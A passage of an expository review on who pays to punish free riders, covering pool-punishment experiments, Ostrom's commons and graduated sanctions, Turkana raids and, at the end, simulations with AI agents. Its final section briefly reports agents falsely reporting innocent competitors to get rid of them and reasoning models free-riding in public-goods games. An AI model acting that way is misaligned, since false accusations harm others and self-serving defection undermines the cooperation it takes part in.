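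In *An economic experiment reveals that humans prefer pool punishment*, Traulsen, Röhl and Milinski (2012) put pool and peer punishment in the same game. In each round, players in fixed groups of five could either receive 40 cents for sitting out or take part and decide whether to contribute 50 cents. The experimenters multiplied the contributions by 3.1 and shared the total among the participants. Before learning who had contributed, a player could pay 50 cents into a punishment pool, which the instructions called "police". Each payment into the pool cost every free rider €1. After seeing the contributions, players could also pay 50 cents for each free rider they wanted to fine €1 themselves.

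For the first ten rounds of the main game, players who contributed but did not punish faced no penalty. For the next 15, they paid the same fine as free riders. Payments into the pool then rose sharply, and peer punishment fell almost to zero. In the eight groups that had both options, a majority paid into the pool in 87.5% of the last ten rounds on average. Some of the change may reflect experience, because the fines for non-punishers always came later in the game. However, similar groups with only peer punishment showed no significant change at the same point.

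However, earnings in groups with only a pool fell by about a third once the pool started fining non-payers. If all five players contributed and paid, each earned 55 cents, not much more than the 40 cents for staying out and far less than the €1.05 they could have earned by contributing without a pool. A single payment would have been enough to deter free riders, because it funded a €1 fine and a player in a group of five saved only 19 cents by not contributing. The other four players paid only to avoid being fined for not paying. Traulsen and colleagues conclude that the groups would have done better to abandon the pool for peer punishment, but no player could stop paying alone without losing money.

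In *The evolution of sanctioning institutions*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2015) ran a longer experiment, with 238 students in Vienna playing 50 rounds in 18 groups of 12 to 14. Before each round, players could choose a game with no punishment, one with peer punishment or one with a punishment pool, or they could stay out. In nine groups, the pool fined only free riders. In the other nine, it also fined contributors who had not paid into it.

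| | Pool fined only free riders | Pool also fined non-payers |
|---|---|---|
| Groups that settled on the pool | 0 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Groups that settled on peer punishment | 3 of 9 | 3 of 9 |
| Players choosing the pool, first round | 31% | 36% |
| Players choosing the pool, last round | 19% | 63% |
| Times that players in the pool game paid into it | 54 of 1,149 | 3,155 of 3,174 |
| Decisions to contribute, across all games | 49% | 88% |

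The payment figures are the clearest evidence from these experiments that funding a central punisher is also subject to the second-order free-rider problem. Players who had chosen a game with a punishment pool still left it empty unless they were fined for not paying into it.

In the groups with fines for non-payers, the pool and peer punishment produced almost identical average earnings, 4.46 and 4.49 units a round. But players with peer punishment shared the burden very unevenly. They punished in only 9% of their decisions, and those who punished averaged 3.78 units, while contributors who left the punishing to them averaged 4.77. With the pool, nearly everyone paid the same, which closed this gap in earnings.

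### Voting for an authority that fines tax evaders

In *Democratic decisions establish stable authorities that overcome the paradox of second-order punishment*, Hilbe, Traulsen and colleagues (2013) tested whether people want an authority to fine non-punishers even if they will not do so themselves. They had 125 biology students at the University of Kiel play 35 rounds in fixed groups of five.

The project and the option to stay out were the same as in Traulsen and colleagues' experiment, but the authority was much cheaper. Players first decided whether to pay a tax. One taxpayer was enough to establish the authority for that round, and everyone learned whether it existed before deciding whether to contribute. Taxpayers each paid 5 cents plus a share of a fixed cost, which was 45 cents for an authority that fined only free riders and 50 cents for one that also fined tax evaders. The fine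 was €1 per offence.

Without fines for tax evasion, paying the tax is a volunteer's dilemma. If nobody pays, selfish players won't contribute and everyone earns nothing from the project. If somebody pays, everyone contributes and earns €1.05 before tax. A lone taxpayer keeps 55 cents of that. If all five players decide independently and with the same probability, each pays about 26% of the time, nobody pays in 23% of rounds, and average earnings are 73 cents. With fines for tax evasion, refusing costs €1 and paying costs at most 55 cents, so everyone pays. The tax then falls to 15 cents each, and earnings rise to 90 cents.

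The students came fairly close to this. In the second block of ten rounds, when every group tried both authorities, players earned an average of 63 cents without fines for tax evasion and 86 cents with them. The share of players who contributed rose from 61% to 96.5%.

For the last 15 rounds, the students chose which authority to play under. In 15 of the groups, they voted by secret ballot, and the majority's decision applied to everyone for the rest of the game. Twelve of these groups chose the authority that fined tax evaders. In the other ten groups, each player chose an authority every round and played only with those who had made the same choice. Eight of these ten groups started with a majority against fining tax evaders. In a questionnaire afterwards, players suggested that they had hoped everyone would eventually play fair without an authority. That happened in none of the ten groups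 and in only one of the 15 that voted.

Groups that voted earned an average of 86 cents a round, compared with 64 cents for those that chose every round. Behaviour in the voting groups did not change significantly over the 15 rounds. The authority lasted all 15 rounds because the experimenters did not allow a second vote, so the result can't show whether a majority would have kept it.

Hilbe and colleagues offer two explanations for the effect of voting. A binding decision may make people think about the long run, and a player may accept a tax more readily if his vote also binds the others. The experiment changed both things at once, so it can't separate them. They go too far in concluding that such an authority can emerge by majority vote but not if individuals can reconsider every round. Among the players who chose every round, support for fining tax evaders rose from 20% in the first five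 rounds to 55% in the last five, and by the end six of the ten groups had a majority for it. Zhang and colleagues' players also chose every round, and six of nine groups settled on a pool that fined tax evaders when they had 50 rounds to learn. Groups that voted did get there sooner, and the delay was expensive for those that didn't.

### When the fund runs short

In Hilbe and colleagues' experiment, a single taxpayer could spend 55 cents and cost the other four players up to €8, because the authority never ran out of money. In *Does the order of punishment matter?*, Ozono, Kamijo and Shimizu (2017) limited the fund to what members had paid in, which raises the question of whom to punish first.

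The players were 172 Japanese students, who played 15 rounds in groups of four, with the same 20 tokens and the same return of 0.4 tokens as in the four-player game. Each player received another 9 tokens a round and could pay any number of these into the fund. The fund took everything from the worst offender, spending one token for each token it removed, then moved on to the next until it ran out of tokens. Depending on the group, it punished only free riders, only non-payers, free riders and then non-payers, or non-payers and then free riders.

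Punishing free riders first worked badly, even though the fund exists to stop them. If three players contribute everything and one contributes nothing, the free rider has 44 tokens. A full fund has only 36, so it runs out before his punishment is complete. Members who paid nothing into the fund then go unpunished, and everyone has less reason to pay into it.

Players paid much more into the fund when it punished non-payers first, and only this rule produced high contributions to the project. A fund that punished only non-payers collected plenty of money, but project contributions stayed low because free riders went unpunished.

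Ozono and colleagues explain why paying becomes attractive with a simple case in which each of four members can pay 1 token into a fund that punishes only non-payers. If the other three pay, the fourth loses 3 tokens by refusing to pay 1. If nobody else pays, he loses nothing by refusing. Each member therefore does best by copying the others, so the group can settle on everyone paying or nobody paying. Paying is also safer, because a member who pays cannot be fined.

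In a second experiment, with 116 students, each token in the fund removed 3 from an offender. The order in which the fund punished free riders and non-payers no longer mattered, because it could afford to punish both. The fund still did worse if it never punished non-payers. But groups that punished both did not earn significantly more than groups that punished only free riders in either experiment. Members kept paying for enforcement even after everyone had started contributing, and this used up much of the gain.

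### Paying a leader

In *Solving the second-order free rider problem in a public goods game*, Ozono, Jin and colleagues (2016) gave each group a leader. Followers decided whether to contribute to the project and then whether to support the leader, who could use their payments to punish any of them and could profit from money left unspent. Leaders who punished both free riders and followers who withheld support got more contributions and more support, and earned more than other leaders.

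This arrangement gives the punisher a selfish reason to punish, which most peer punishers lack. But leaders chose their own policies, so some of the difference may come from the leaders themselves or their groups. A leader can also profit by punishing only those who fail to pay him. The fund that did this in the other experiment was well supported but did little to help the project.

The experimenters had also chosen the leader. An earlier study, *Solving social dilemma through concentrated punishment by a leader* (Ozono, 2015), examined whether players would create a leader themselves by concentrating their support on one person, who could then punish free riders and non-supporters. They rarely did, even when it would probably have made the group better off. Ozono interprets this as reluctance to hand over power.

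### What groups will pay for enforcement

A group may reject a central punisher simply because it costs too much. Kamei and colleagues separated this reason from the temptation to avoid paying by charging every member automatically if the group adopted a formal system of fines. Students at Brown University played in fixed groups of five. They voted up to six times on whether to use this system or peer punishment, and played four rounds after each vote.

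Groups chose the formal system in 75 of 87 votes when it had no fixed cost, but in only 27 of 96 when it cost each member 5 tokens a round. Purely selfish players should have chosen it in both cases, since each would earn 40 tokens, or 35 after the charge, if everyone contributed, instead of 20. But peer punishment worked better than a theory of purely selfish players predicts, so groups had little to gain by paying 5 tokens a head for formal fines. Markussen, Putterman and Tyran found a similar pattern in a companion experiment with charges of 2 and 8 tokens.

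Groups that chose formal fines also had to vote on whom to fine and how much. About 13% of individual votes were for fining contributions to the project, but fewer than 3% of group decisions were. Voting blocked most antisocial punishment because a hostile player needed two others to agree before the group fined a contributor, whereas with peer punishment he could impose the fine on his own.

A fine may also be more effective when the group chooses it. Kamei and colleagues cite a 2006 experiment by Tyran and Feld in which about 60% of groups voted for a fine too small to make contributing profitable. These groups did better than groups on which the experimenters imposed the same fine. Cooperative groups may have been more likely to vote for the fine, but the vote may also have reassured people that others meant to contribute.

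### Who makes people pay

A central fund can remove the second-order problem if it punishes non-payers as well as free riders and has enough money for both. Each member then has a selfish reason to pay as long as others do. The group doesn't need another rule against people who let non-payers off, because the same body punishes both offences. If the fund punishes only free riders, members can still leave it to others to pay for the punishment, although Yamagishi's result suggests that some people will pay anyway, especially when a small fund is enough to threaten everyone.

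Even when a fund punishes people who don't pay into it, the group still has to choose and supervise it. Students in Hilbe and colleagues' experiment only had to put a piece of paper in a box, but Kamei and colleagues point out that a government which serves its citizens depends on them to learn about political issues, watch what politicians do and vote. Each citizen can leave this work to others.

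The experimenters again collected the fines, so they also supplied most of the compulsion. Zhang and colleagues deliberately excluded corruption and revenge. Hilbe and colleagues made the losing side accept the result of the vote for 15 rounds, although players could still stay out and collect 40 cents. Zhang and colleagues note that nobody can opt out of something like the global climate.

Outside the laboratory, a member who refuses to pay into the fund may also refuse to pay the fine, and somebody then has to take it from him. If the fund does not yet have an officer strong enough to do that, the members must again decide which of them will take the risk.

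## Field evidence on graduated sanctions in commons and punishment in small societies

Villagers who share a forest and farmers who share a canal have dealt with cheats for centuries, usually without an outside authority to enforce their rules day to day. They had far more at stake than laboratory players, since a farmer who misses his turn at the water may lose his crop. Their records suggest that lasting communities rarely rely on people to punish cheats when doing so leaves the punisher worse off. Instead, they pay guards, arrange the work so that the person whom cheating would hurt most is already watching, and keep the first fine small.

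Forests, pastures and irrigation canals are common-pool resources, meaning it is hard to keep users out and what one user takes is no longer there for others. In *Governing the Commons*, the political scientist Elinor Ostrom (1990) compared communities in Switzerland, Japan, Spain and the Philippines that had managed such resources for generations. Their rules differed greatly, so she looked for broader conditions they shared and listed eight "design principles".

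In her successful cases, everyone knows who may use the resource and where it ends, the rules suit local conditions, and most users can take part in changing them. Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply, the government accepts their right to organise, and large systems consist of smaller units nested inside bigger ones. The other two principles concern enforcement. Monitors are users themselves or answer to the users, and anyone who breaks a rule faces graduated sanctions, which start small and rise for serious or repeated offences.

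Ostrom recognised that monitoring one's neighbours is partly a second-order problem, and that these communities had somehow solved it. She also found their fines surprisingly low, rarely more than a small fraction of what the offender could gain by breaking the rule.

### The water courts of eastern Spain

Near Valencia, the river Turia feeds eight main canals that irrigate 16,000 hectares. More than 80% of the farms cover less than one hectare. In 1435, a group of 84 farmers from two of the canals met in a monastery to approve formal rules, and some of their customs were even older. In the usual dry conditions, water passes from farm to farm in a fixed order. Each farmer takes as much as he needs when it reaches him, as long as he wastes none. If he hasn't opened his gate when the water arrives, he has to wait for the next round.

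The farmers on each canal elect a syndic, a chief officer who must farm land that the canal serves. He can fine offenders and appoints ditch-riders to patrol the canal. The syndics of seven canals sit together every Thursday as a water court, the Tribunal de las Aguas, outside a door of Valencia's cathedral. They hear disputes in front of a crowd, without lawyers, and decide on the spot. The syndic whose canal is involved takes no part in the judgment.

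The best figures come from Castellón, another irrigation district in the region with similar institutions, where the books of fines for 1443 and 1486 survive. Ostrom takes these figures from the historian Thomas Glick. Officials imposed 441 fines in 1443 and 499 in 1486, more than one a day. Guards brought about two thirds of the cases and farmers the rest. About 42% of the cases involved attempts to get water illegally, and most of the others involved damage, such as flooding a road or a neighbour's field.

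Ostrom estimates that recorded thefts in Castellón amounted to 0.8% of the opportunities to steal water. There were about 1,000 irrigators, and if the water took two weeks to go round, each had about 25 chances a year to take it out of turn. About 200 thefts were recorded out of these 25,000 opportunities. Even if the guards missed three thefts out of every four, the true rate would be about 3%. The estimate is rough because it depends on a guess about the length of the rotation and allows each farmer only one opportunity per round.

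The rules allowed large fines, but Glick found that the fines actually imposed were a few pennies at most. They varied with the seriousness of the offence, the state of the economy and probably the offender's ability to pay. The syndic received two thirds of each fine and the accuser one third.

A third of a few pennies can't have motivated a guard much. He had better reasons to be diligent, because the farmers paid him and spent their days beside the canal, where they could see how well he worked. A syndic or ditch-rider who let people cheat could lose his position. The arrangement resembles a punishment pool, except that the members who funded it could observe the enforcement they paid for.

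### Closed mountains in Japan

The political scientist Margaret McKean studied three Japanese villages, Hirano, Nagaike and Yamanaka, which shared mountain land that supplied timber, thatch, animal fodder, firewood and fertiliser. Ostrom uses McKean's work to describe a different way of catching cheats. The villages opened the mountain only on certain days, so a patrol could tell that anyone there on another day was breaking the rules, without measuring what they had taken.

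Open days were also easy to supervise. In one village, each household sent one adult to cut the winter fodder. The cutters lined up, waited for the temple bell and advanced together with their sickles. They later tied the dried grass into equal bundles, divided these into one cluster per household and assigned the clusters by lottery. A household had little opportunity to take extra and could not arrange a better share.

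Most villages hired "detectives", who patrolled every day on horseback in pairs. In some places this was one of the most respected jobs open to a young man, while in others every eligible man took a turn. One village had no detectives and let anybody report an offence.

An occasional offender settled the matter quietly by giving the detectives cash and sake, which they kept for their own entertainment. He also lost whatever he had cut, and the village held his tools and horse until he paid a fine. Fines ranged from very low to extremely high, depending on how serious the offence was and how readily he made amends. In the worst cases, the village could ostracise or banish a household. Detectives expected more offences and kept themselves well supplied with sake just before an opening day, when people grew impatient.

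Enforcement could also be tactful. A former detective from Hirano told McKean that he once found thirty people on the closed mountain, including the heads of leading households. They were cutting poles for their vegetable plots because they believed the headman had set the opening day too late to save the crop. The village fined them, but in the form of a donation to the local school.

In the Swiss village of Törbel, the official who enforced the grazing limit had a more direct stake in the fines, because he kept half of each one. The limit, set by a rule of 1517, barred each citizen from sending more cows to the shared summer pasture than he could feed through the winter. Violations were hard to hide because the herdsmen had to count each family's cows anyway to work out its share of the summer's cheese.

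### Why it pays to watch

The philosopher Jon Elster wrote in 1989 that punishment "almost invariably is costly to the punisher", while its benefits are spread across the group. Ostrom replied that people in the commons she studied do monitor each other, so they either lose less or gain more by doing it than theorists assume.

Farmers on a Spanish canal lose very little by monitoring each other. The farmer whose turn is next is already waiting at his gate, and every extra minute his neighbour takes shortens his own turn. His neighbour's presence also keeps him from starting early. Rotation therefore solves the volunteer's dilemma on each turn by giving one known member a much larger stake than the rest. But that farmer has less reason to care about a theft two kilometres away, so ditch-riders still have to watch the rest of the canal.

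Watching also provides information. Ostrom explains why this is valuable with the idea of quasi-voluntary compliance, which the political scientist Margaret Levi used to describe taxpayers. Most people are willing to pay their taxes as long as others pay, and knowing that officials pursue evaders reassures them.

A farmer who follows the rules only as long as his neighbours do has to find out whether they are following them. If he watches and sees no cheating, he learns that he can safely continue. If he catches someone, he learns who it was and why, and can judge whether the rule is breaking down. Monitoring therefore gives him useful information even when he finds no cheating, whereas in the standard analysis an uneventful patrol is a pure loss.

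This argument explains watching better than it explains punishing. A farmer who has seen a theft gains no further information by confronting the thief. Gossip also lets some people learn from their neighbours' patrols without patrolling themselves. Ostrom adds that a person who catches a cheat gains status as a protector of the commons, which is closer to a reward for enforcement. Laboratory players gave punishers no such rewards in Kiyonari and Barclay's experiments, although people did trust punishers more in Jordan and colleagues' study. A village, where people know each other for life, is a better place than a laboratory to earn that trust.

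Some emergencies overwhelm these incentives. During a severe drought in the Japanese village of Shiwa, both farmers and guards were strongly tempted to break the dikes and steal water. Every adult man then patrolled every night until the drought ended, so that they could all watch one another.

### Why the first fine is small

Economists have a well-known argument for doing the opposite. Gary Becker set it out in *Crime and Punishment: An Economic Approach* (1968). Suppose that an offender gains G, and with probability p the authorities catch him and fine him F. If he keeps what he gained, the fine deters him only when

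pF > G.

A community could save money by patrolling rarely and fining heavily, because raising the probability of detection, p, requires more guards, while raising the fine, F, requires only a change in the rules. If it caught one thief in a hundred, the fine would have to be more than 100 times the gain from stealing.

Castellón had frequent patrols and tiny fines. A fine smaller than the gain can't satisfy this condition even if the guards catch everyone. Confiscation changes the calculation, because a thief who loses his haul when caught gains G only if he escapes. The condition then becomes

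pF > (1 − p)G.

Small fines can deter even selfish people if detection is nearly certain and the offender has to hand over what he took. If the guards catch nine thieves out of ten, any fine above a ninth of the gain is enough. If they catch only half, the fine must exceed the whole gain. The Japanese villages came close to these conditions with their closed mountains and confiscated harvests. These conditions fit stolen irrigation water less well, since the thief's field may already have soaked it up. In such cases, deterrence also depends on the offender's fear for his reputation and the threat of harsher penalties later.

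Low first fines also allow for mistakes and for disagreement over what a rule means. Ostrom's example is a rule that each irrigator must send one person for one day to clean the canal. A household that sends a child of nine, or an adult who works for four hours, might believe it has complied. A heavy fine would punish an honest misunderstanding as if it were deliberate cheating.

Hardship is another reason to be lenient. A farmer who takes water to save a dying crop may have followed the rules for twenty years and may go on doing so. Ostrom argues that a large fine could make him resentful and less willing to comply. The neighbour who catches him also knows that he might be in the same position himself one day. During the depression of the 1930s, almost everybody in Yamanaka broke the rules, and the commons survived. Witnesses kept quiet out of sympathy, trusting that the offenders were acting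 from need and that the trouble would pass.

The first fine also helps the group find out what kind of offender it has caught. He learns from it that people are watching and that others in his position would probably be caught too. His neighbours need a stronger penalty only if he carries on. In Castellón, two thirds of the people fined in a given year appeared in that year's book only once, and about 4% appeared more than five times. One quarrelsome man accused others of theft five times in 1486 and faced 13 accusations himself, but Glick found very few cases like his.

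The last reason bears most directly on the second-order problem. Ostrom thought that low fines kept the guards from deeply antagonising the farmers, who were known for fighting over water at the slightest provocation. In Becker's calculation, the chance of punishment does not depend on its size. But a village guard may ignore an offence if enforcing the rule would ruin a neighbour. A heavier fine can then reduce the chance that anyone imposes it, and the expected penalty may fall. A guard who keeps a share of a very large fine also has a reason to accuse innocent people.

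Iwasa and Lee analysed the question formally in 2013, and their paper's title gives the main result: *Graduated punishment is efficient in resource management if people are heterogeneous*. The four-player game suggests one reason these differences matter. Free riding there gains a player 12 tokens, and a punisher can remove 3 of the free rider's tokens by spending 1. If the group fines every offence 15 tokens, each honest mistake destroys 20 tokens, including the 5 spent on punishing. If it fines a first offence 3 tokens and later ones 15, a single mistake destroys only 4. A deliberate cheat gains 9 tokens from the first offence but loses 3 on each one after that. If some people hardly ever offend and others do so whenever it is profitable, this schedule deters repeat offences by the second group while punishing the first only lightly.

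The schedule also lets every cheat profit from one offence. This does little harm in a village with a stable population, where people remember who has cheated. It would do a lot of harm where people could cheat, leave and come back under another name, because they would be treated as first offenders each time.

Van Klingeren and Buskens (2024), in *Graduated sanctioning, endogenous institutions and sustainable cooperation in common-pool resources*, tested graduated sanctions in a laboratory game about a shared resource. Some groups used graduated sanctions and others used strict ones, and the researchers either imposed the type of sanction or let the players choose it. The results supported the effectiveness of graduated sanctions. This evidence is useful because the experimenters could assign sanctions to groups, which historians cannot do. But the players did not have to live alongside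 the people they punished, so the experiment probably leaves out much of the resentment that low fines are meant to avoid.

### Successes, failures and missing cases

Ostrom says she selected her long-lasting cases because they had lasted while others had failed. This limits what we can learn from them about the causes of success. If three quarters of both surviving and failed commons used graduated sanctions, the sanctions would not help us predict which commons survive, but nobody could discover this by studying only survivors. However, she also examined failures in Turkey, Sri Lanka and California, and she called her list of principles speculative.

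In *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010) reviewed 91 studies published after Ostrom's book. They coded 77 cases for whether each had succeeded and whether each of Ostrom's principles was present. Many descriptions were too vague to code on every point, so the totals vary.

| Condition | Successful cases that had it | Failed cases that had it |
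|---|---|---|
| Monitors present | 32 of 35 | 10 of 28 |
| Monitors are users or answer to them | 27 of 29 | 1 of 9 |
| Graduated sanctions | 13 of 17 | 7 of 19 |
| Quick, cheap ways to settle disputes | 26 of 28 | 8 of 14 |
| Most users can help change the rules | 20 of 26 | 7 of 23 |

Graduated sanctions were present in 76% of the successful cases and 37% of the failed ones (p = 0.019). Success was much more strongly linked to having accountable monitors. This gives some reason to think that who does the monitoring matters more than whether penalties are graduated, although only nine failed cases could be coded for accountability.

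The comparison corrects the worst effect of studying only commons that survived, but other biases remain. A commons that collapsed long ago may have left no records. Fewer than half of the 77 cases contained enough information about sanctions, and a researcher who finds a thriving forest may be more inclined to describe how the villagers enforce their rules. Cox and colleagues worked at Indiana University, in the research community Ostrom had built, and did not have a second person code every case. They tried to guard against bias by following the original researchers' judgments over their own.

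A case without graduated sanctions may have had heavy fines from the first offence or no sanctions at all. The counts therefore support graduated sanctions over whatever the other communities were doing, but they do not show that small first fines work better than large ones.

The condition of a commons can also affect how it is policed. Cox and colleagues describe a study by Agrawal and Chhatre of 95 community forests in India, in which forests with guards were in worse condition than those without. The researchers concluded that villagers hired guards because their forests were in poor condition. Two other statistical studies, of forests in the Indian Himalaya and of 48 irrigation systems, found better results where there were guards. It is also unclear whether low fines keep people loyal to the rules or whether communities are lenient because few of their members cheat. Ostrom's villages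 had many other advantages, including stable populations, a shared future and no great differences of wealth.

Rules do little if nobody enforces them. Three forest communities in Maharashtra, India, all had graduated penalties, but only the one that strictly enforced them managed its forest well. Two forests in Nepal had hired guards. In one, local users hired the guards, paid them with a contribution from each household and supervised their work. In the other, the authorities paid the guards, users had no part in supervising them, and people were beginning to take too much timber.

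Some critics doubt that sanctions are necessary. The anthropologist Frances Cleaver found that people in the Nkayi district of Zimbabwe preferred negotiating agreement over water to imposing penalties. The village that cooperated best over water also had the liveliest social life, with savings clubs, church groups and frequent parties. People with so many ties to each other have a lot to lose by cheating, even if nobody fines them. This is still a kind of enforcement, similar to the shunning Panchanathan and Boyd describe, but it doesn't require guards or a schedule of fines.

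### Forest patrols in Ethiopia

The Spanish and Japanese guards were paid, in money or in sake. Ethiopian forest users provide better evidence about people who patrol without pay. In *Conditional Cooperation and Costly Monitoring Explain Success in Forest Commons Management*, Rustagi, Engel and Kosfeld (2010) studied 49 groups that managed parts of a natural forest. They had members play a cooperation game to identify conditional cooperators, who contribute more when others contribute more. They then asked members how much time they spent patrolling and compared the results with the state of the forest.

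Groups with a larger share of conditional cooperators had healthier forests. Conditional cooperators also spent more time on patrols, which the researchers identified as one of the main ways they kept others cooperating. Patrolling takes time away from a person's own fields and herds, while the whole group benefits from the trees saved, so the simple theory predicts that these people would have left it to others.

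The study links a motive measured in an experimental game to work that people do outside the game and to a result that matters to them. But people were not randomly assigned to groups, so members of a group with a good forest may have become more cooperative because their cooperation had worked.

In *The Interdependence of Formal Rules and Civic Capital*, a later paper on Ethiopian forests, Rustagi used the diet of cattle to narrow down the explanation. Cattle browse on young broadleaf trees but avoid conifers, so cooperation and enforced rules should help only the broadleaf trees if they work by keeping cattle out of the forest. He found this pattern, with the largest effect on the species that cattle damage most. Better soil or more rain would probably have helped both kinds of tree, so neither is a likely explanation.

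Surveys and experiments traced the effect to civic-minded users who enforced the rules. Their enforcement deterred free riders and made other people more optimistic that their neighbours would cooperate. Rustagi concludes that success requires both formal rules and people willing to uphold them. Writing down Ostrom's principles doesn't guarantee that a village will have such people.

### Cowards and deserters among the Turkana

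In *Punishment sustains large-scale cooperation in prestate warfare* (2011), Sarah Mathew and Robert Boyd examined how people without a central government punish men who run away from battle. They gathered accounts of 88 recent raids by the Turkana, nomadic herders in East Africa who raid neighbouring peoples for cattle. Several hundred men took part in a typical raid, and many of them were neither related nor in daily contact.

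Each warrior runs a real risk of death. If the raid succeeds, others share the benefits, including Turkana who stayed home and are safer because their enemies fear them. A man can improve his chances of survival by turning back on the way or hanging back during the fighting, and some men do. Mathew and Boyd found that their communities punish them. Men of the offender's age group may tie him up and beat him, and he may have to give up an animal from his herd.

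The punishers reduce their burden by acting together. People first discuss what happened and whether the man deserves punishment, and nobody attacks him alone. He can't easily take revenge on a whole age group, and he has little support if most people agree that he did wrong. This resembles the coordinated punishment that Boyd, Gintis and Bowles modelled, in which each punisher loses less as more join in.

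Mathew and Boyd concluded that punishment can sustain dangerous cooperation among people who are neither kin nor close acquaintances. They also noted that the norms of warfare benefited the Turkana as a whole, about half a million people, sometimes at the expense of smaller groups within the population. The evidence comes from people's accounts of past raids, so we can't tell from it how many men would have fled if nobody had feared a beating. The cooperation also harmed the Turkana's neighbours, who lost cattle and sometimes their lives, and who would have been better off if the Turkana had enforced their norms less effectively.

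### Is costly punishment a product of the laboratory?

The philosopher Francesco Guala argued in *Reciprocity: Weak or Strong?* (2012) that economists had read too much into their punishment experiments. He distinguished a narrow and a wide interpretation of these experiments. On the narrow interpretation, they show that people have an urge to punish unfairness and help to measure it. On the wide interpretation, cooperation outside the laboratory depends on people acting on this urge at a loss to themselves. Guala accepted the narrow interpretation but found very little evidence for the wide one.

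Guala reviewed what anthropologists and historians had recorded and found that people in small societies do enforce norms, but mostly by means that demand little of them, such as gossip, mockery and avoiding the offender. In one of the studies he drew on, the anthropologist Polly Wiessner analysed 308 conversations among the Ju/'hoansi of the Kalahari and found that people usually criticised offenders in company, which kept the risk to each critic low. When a community uses violence, its members tend to agree on it first and act together. Guala found hardly any cases of a lone individual accepting a substantial loss to punish a free rider on behalf of the group, which is what the players in Zurich seemed to be doing.

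Ostrom's cases fit his account rather well. The farmer at his gate is protecting his own water, the ditch-rider is paid for his work, and the court meets in public with the community's support. None of them is like a player who spends his own tokens to fine a stranger and expects nothing in return.

Guala's critics had several answers. One was that people seldom have to carry out a threat that works, so observers in a well-ordered society will see little punishment even if fear of it keeps everyone in line. Fehr and Gächter's players, for instance, contributed more before anyone had imposed a fine. The point is fair but difficult to test, because a society that never needs punishment would look the same. Mathew and Boyd's study of Turkana raids is stronger evidence, since cowards and deserters kept appearing and their communities kept punishing them. It refutes the idea that small societies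 rely on gossip alone, but not Guala's claim about individuals, because the Turkana punished collectively.

The Ethiopian patrols come closer to doing so. Forest users gave up their own time to enforce rules that benefited the whole group, and those who cooperated in the experimental game patrolled the most. But they patrolled among neighbours and protected a forest they used themselves. Researchers had to look among strangers to find individuals who punished others with nothing to gain.

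### Strangers who litter and block escalators

For *Norm Enforcement in the City* (2012), Loukas Balafoutas and Nikos Nikiforakis had actors break two rules in the main underground station in Athens, by littering or by standing on the side of the escalator left free for walking. The station was so crowded that passengers who objected could hardly expect to meet the offender again. Only a small minority objected, and men did so more often than women. Passengers were much less likely to object to littering than to blocking the escalator, although the rule against littering was better known.

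The difference may arise because a person stuck behind someone blocking an escalator gains a few seconds by asking him to move, whereas litter harms everybody slightly and nobody in particular. If so, the escalator passengers, like the Spanish farmer waiting for his water, had a personal reason to enforce the rule. Littering is then the better test of whether people will punish for the public good, and few people confronted litterers.

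In 2014 the two researchers, with Bettina Rockenbach, published a similar experiment conducted in Germany. In some trials, the actor appeared to need help after dropping litter, so passengers could punish him by refusing to help. Some people confronted him and some withheld help, but fewer confronted him when they could withhold help instead. Strangers did not reward people who had spoken up. The results are consistent with Panchanathan and Boyd's argument that refusing a favour is an attractive way to punish.

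The same team then varied how serious the littering was. In laboratory games, people usually punish larger offences more heavily, and many models depend on this. At the station, passengers were no more likely to confront someone or refuse him help after a serious violation than after a minor one. They feared retaliation more when the violation was worse, perhaps because a person who openly flouts a rule seems more likely to retaliate.

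The villages Ostrom studied set penalties that increased with the seriousness of the offence, and they could impose the heaviest ones because a court, an assembly or the whole community supported them. A passenger at the station had no such support and was most afraid to approach the offenders who most needed correcting.

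## Simulations in which AI agents can punish one another

Researchers have also run games like these with AI agents in place of people. There is little evidence on whether such agents will pay to punish a rule-breaker, partly because few studies make them pay. The most detailed results come from simulations in which agents could report each other for free. Those simulations produced too much enforcement, because badly trained agents reported innocent competitors to get rid of them.

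The agents in the recent studies are language models, AI systems that respond to text with text. A program sends the model the rules of the game and the results so far, and the model returns a decision, usually with a reason. The program then calculates the payoffs and reports them before the next round. The players are often copies of one model, so none stands out as the obvious choice to do the punishing, which makes the volunteer's dilemma harder to solve.

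Before language models, researchers used agents that learned from rewards by trial and error. Köster and colleagues reported in 2022 that these agents learned to enforce and obey a useful taboo better when their group also had a pointless one. Vinitsky and colleagues showed that agents could learn a group's norms by observing which behaviour others punished.

### Which models paid to punish

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had language models play Gürerk and colleagues' game, in which players choose every round between a group with sanctions and one without. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds. They faced the same prices as in the original game and had the same 20 tokens for the project and 20 for rewards and fines. When all seven were in one group, a player got back about 0.23 tokens for each token it contributed, so it lost about 15 tokens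 by contributing all 20.

The agents saw what others had contributed and how they had used sanctions, but the program changed every agent's label each round, so agents could not build reputations or take revenge on a known punisher.

The researchers compared four ordinary models with several reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering.

| Model | Average contribution | Chose the group with sanctions | Contributed 5 tokens or fewer | Punishments per reward | Implied tokens spent on punishment |
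|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary models** | | | | | |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 0% | 0.05 | 0.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0% | 0.00 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 59% | 0% | 0.50 | 1.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 100% | 0% | 0.06 | 1.1 |
| **Reasoning models** | | | | | |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 69% | 0.60 | 0.9 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 48% | 51% | 0.08 | 0.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 43% | 7% | 0.22 | 0.5 |
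| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0% | 0.71 | 1.3 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 70% | 30% | 0.88 | 2.6 |

The last column is a rough estimate per agent per round, calculated from the published averages. A reward only moves a token from one agent to another, so it doesn't change the group's average earnings. Average earnings should equal 40 tokens, plus 0.6 for each token contributed, minus 4 for each token spent on punishment. GPT-4o agents earned almost exactly what this formula gives when no tokens are spent on punishment, which fits their reported ratio of zero.

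The reasoning models contributed less than the ordinary ones, and some often gave little or nothing. But the calculation does not suggest that they spent less on punishment. The o1-mini agents joined the group with sanctions only 28% of the time, so they must have spent about 3 tokens a round on punishment while they were in it. The study is good evidence that these reasoning models were first-order free riders, but not that they were also second-order free riders. The averages don't show whether agents fined free riders or contributors, or how many agents in each group did so.

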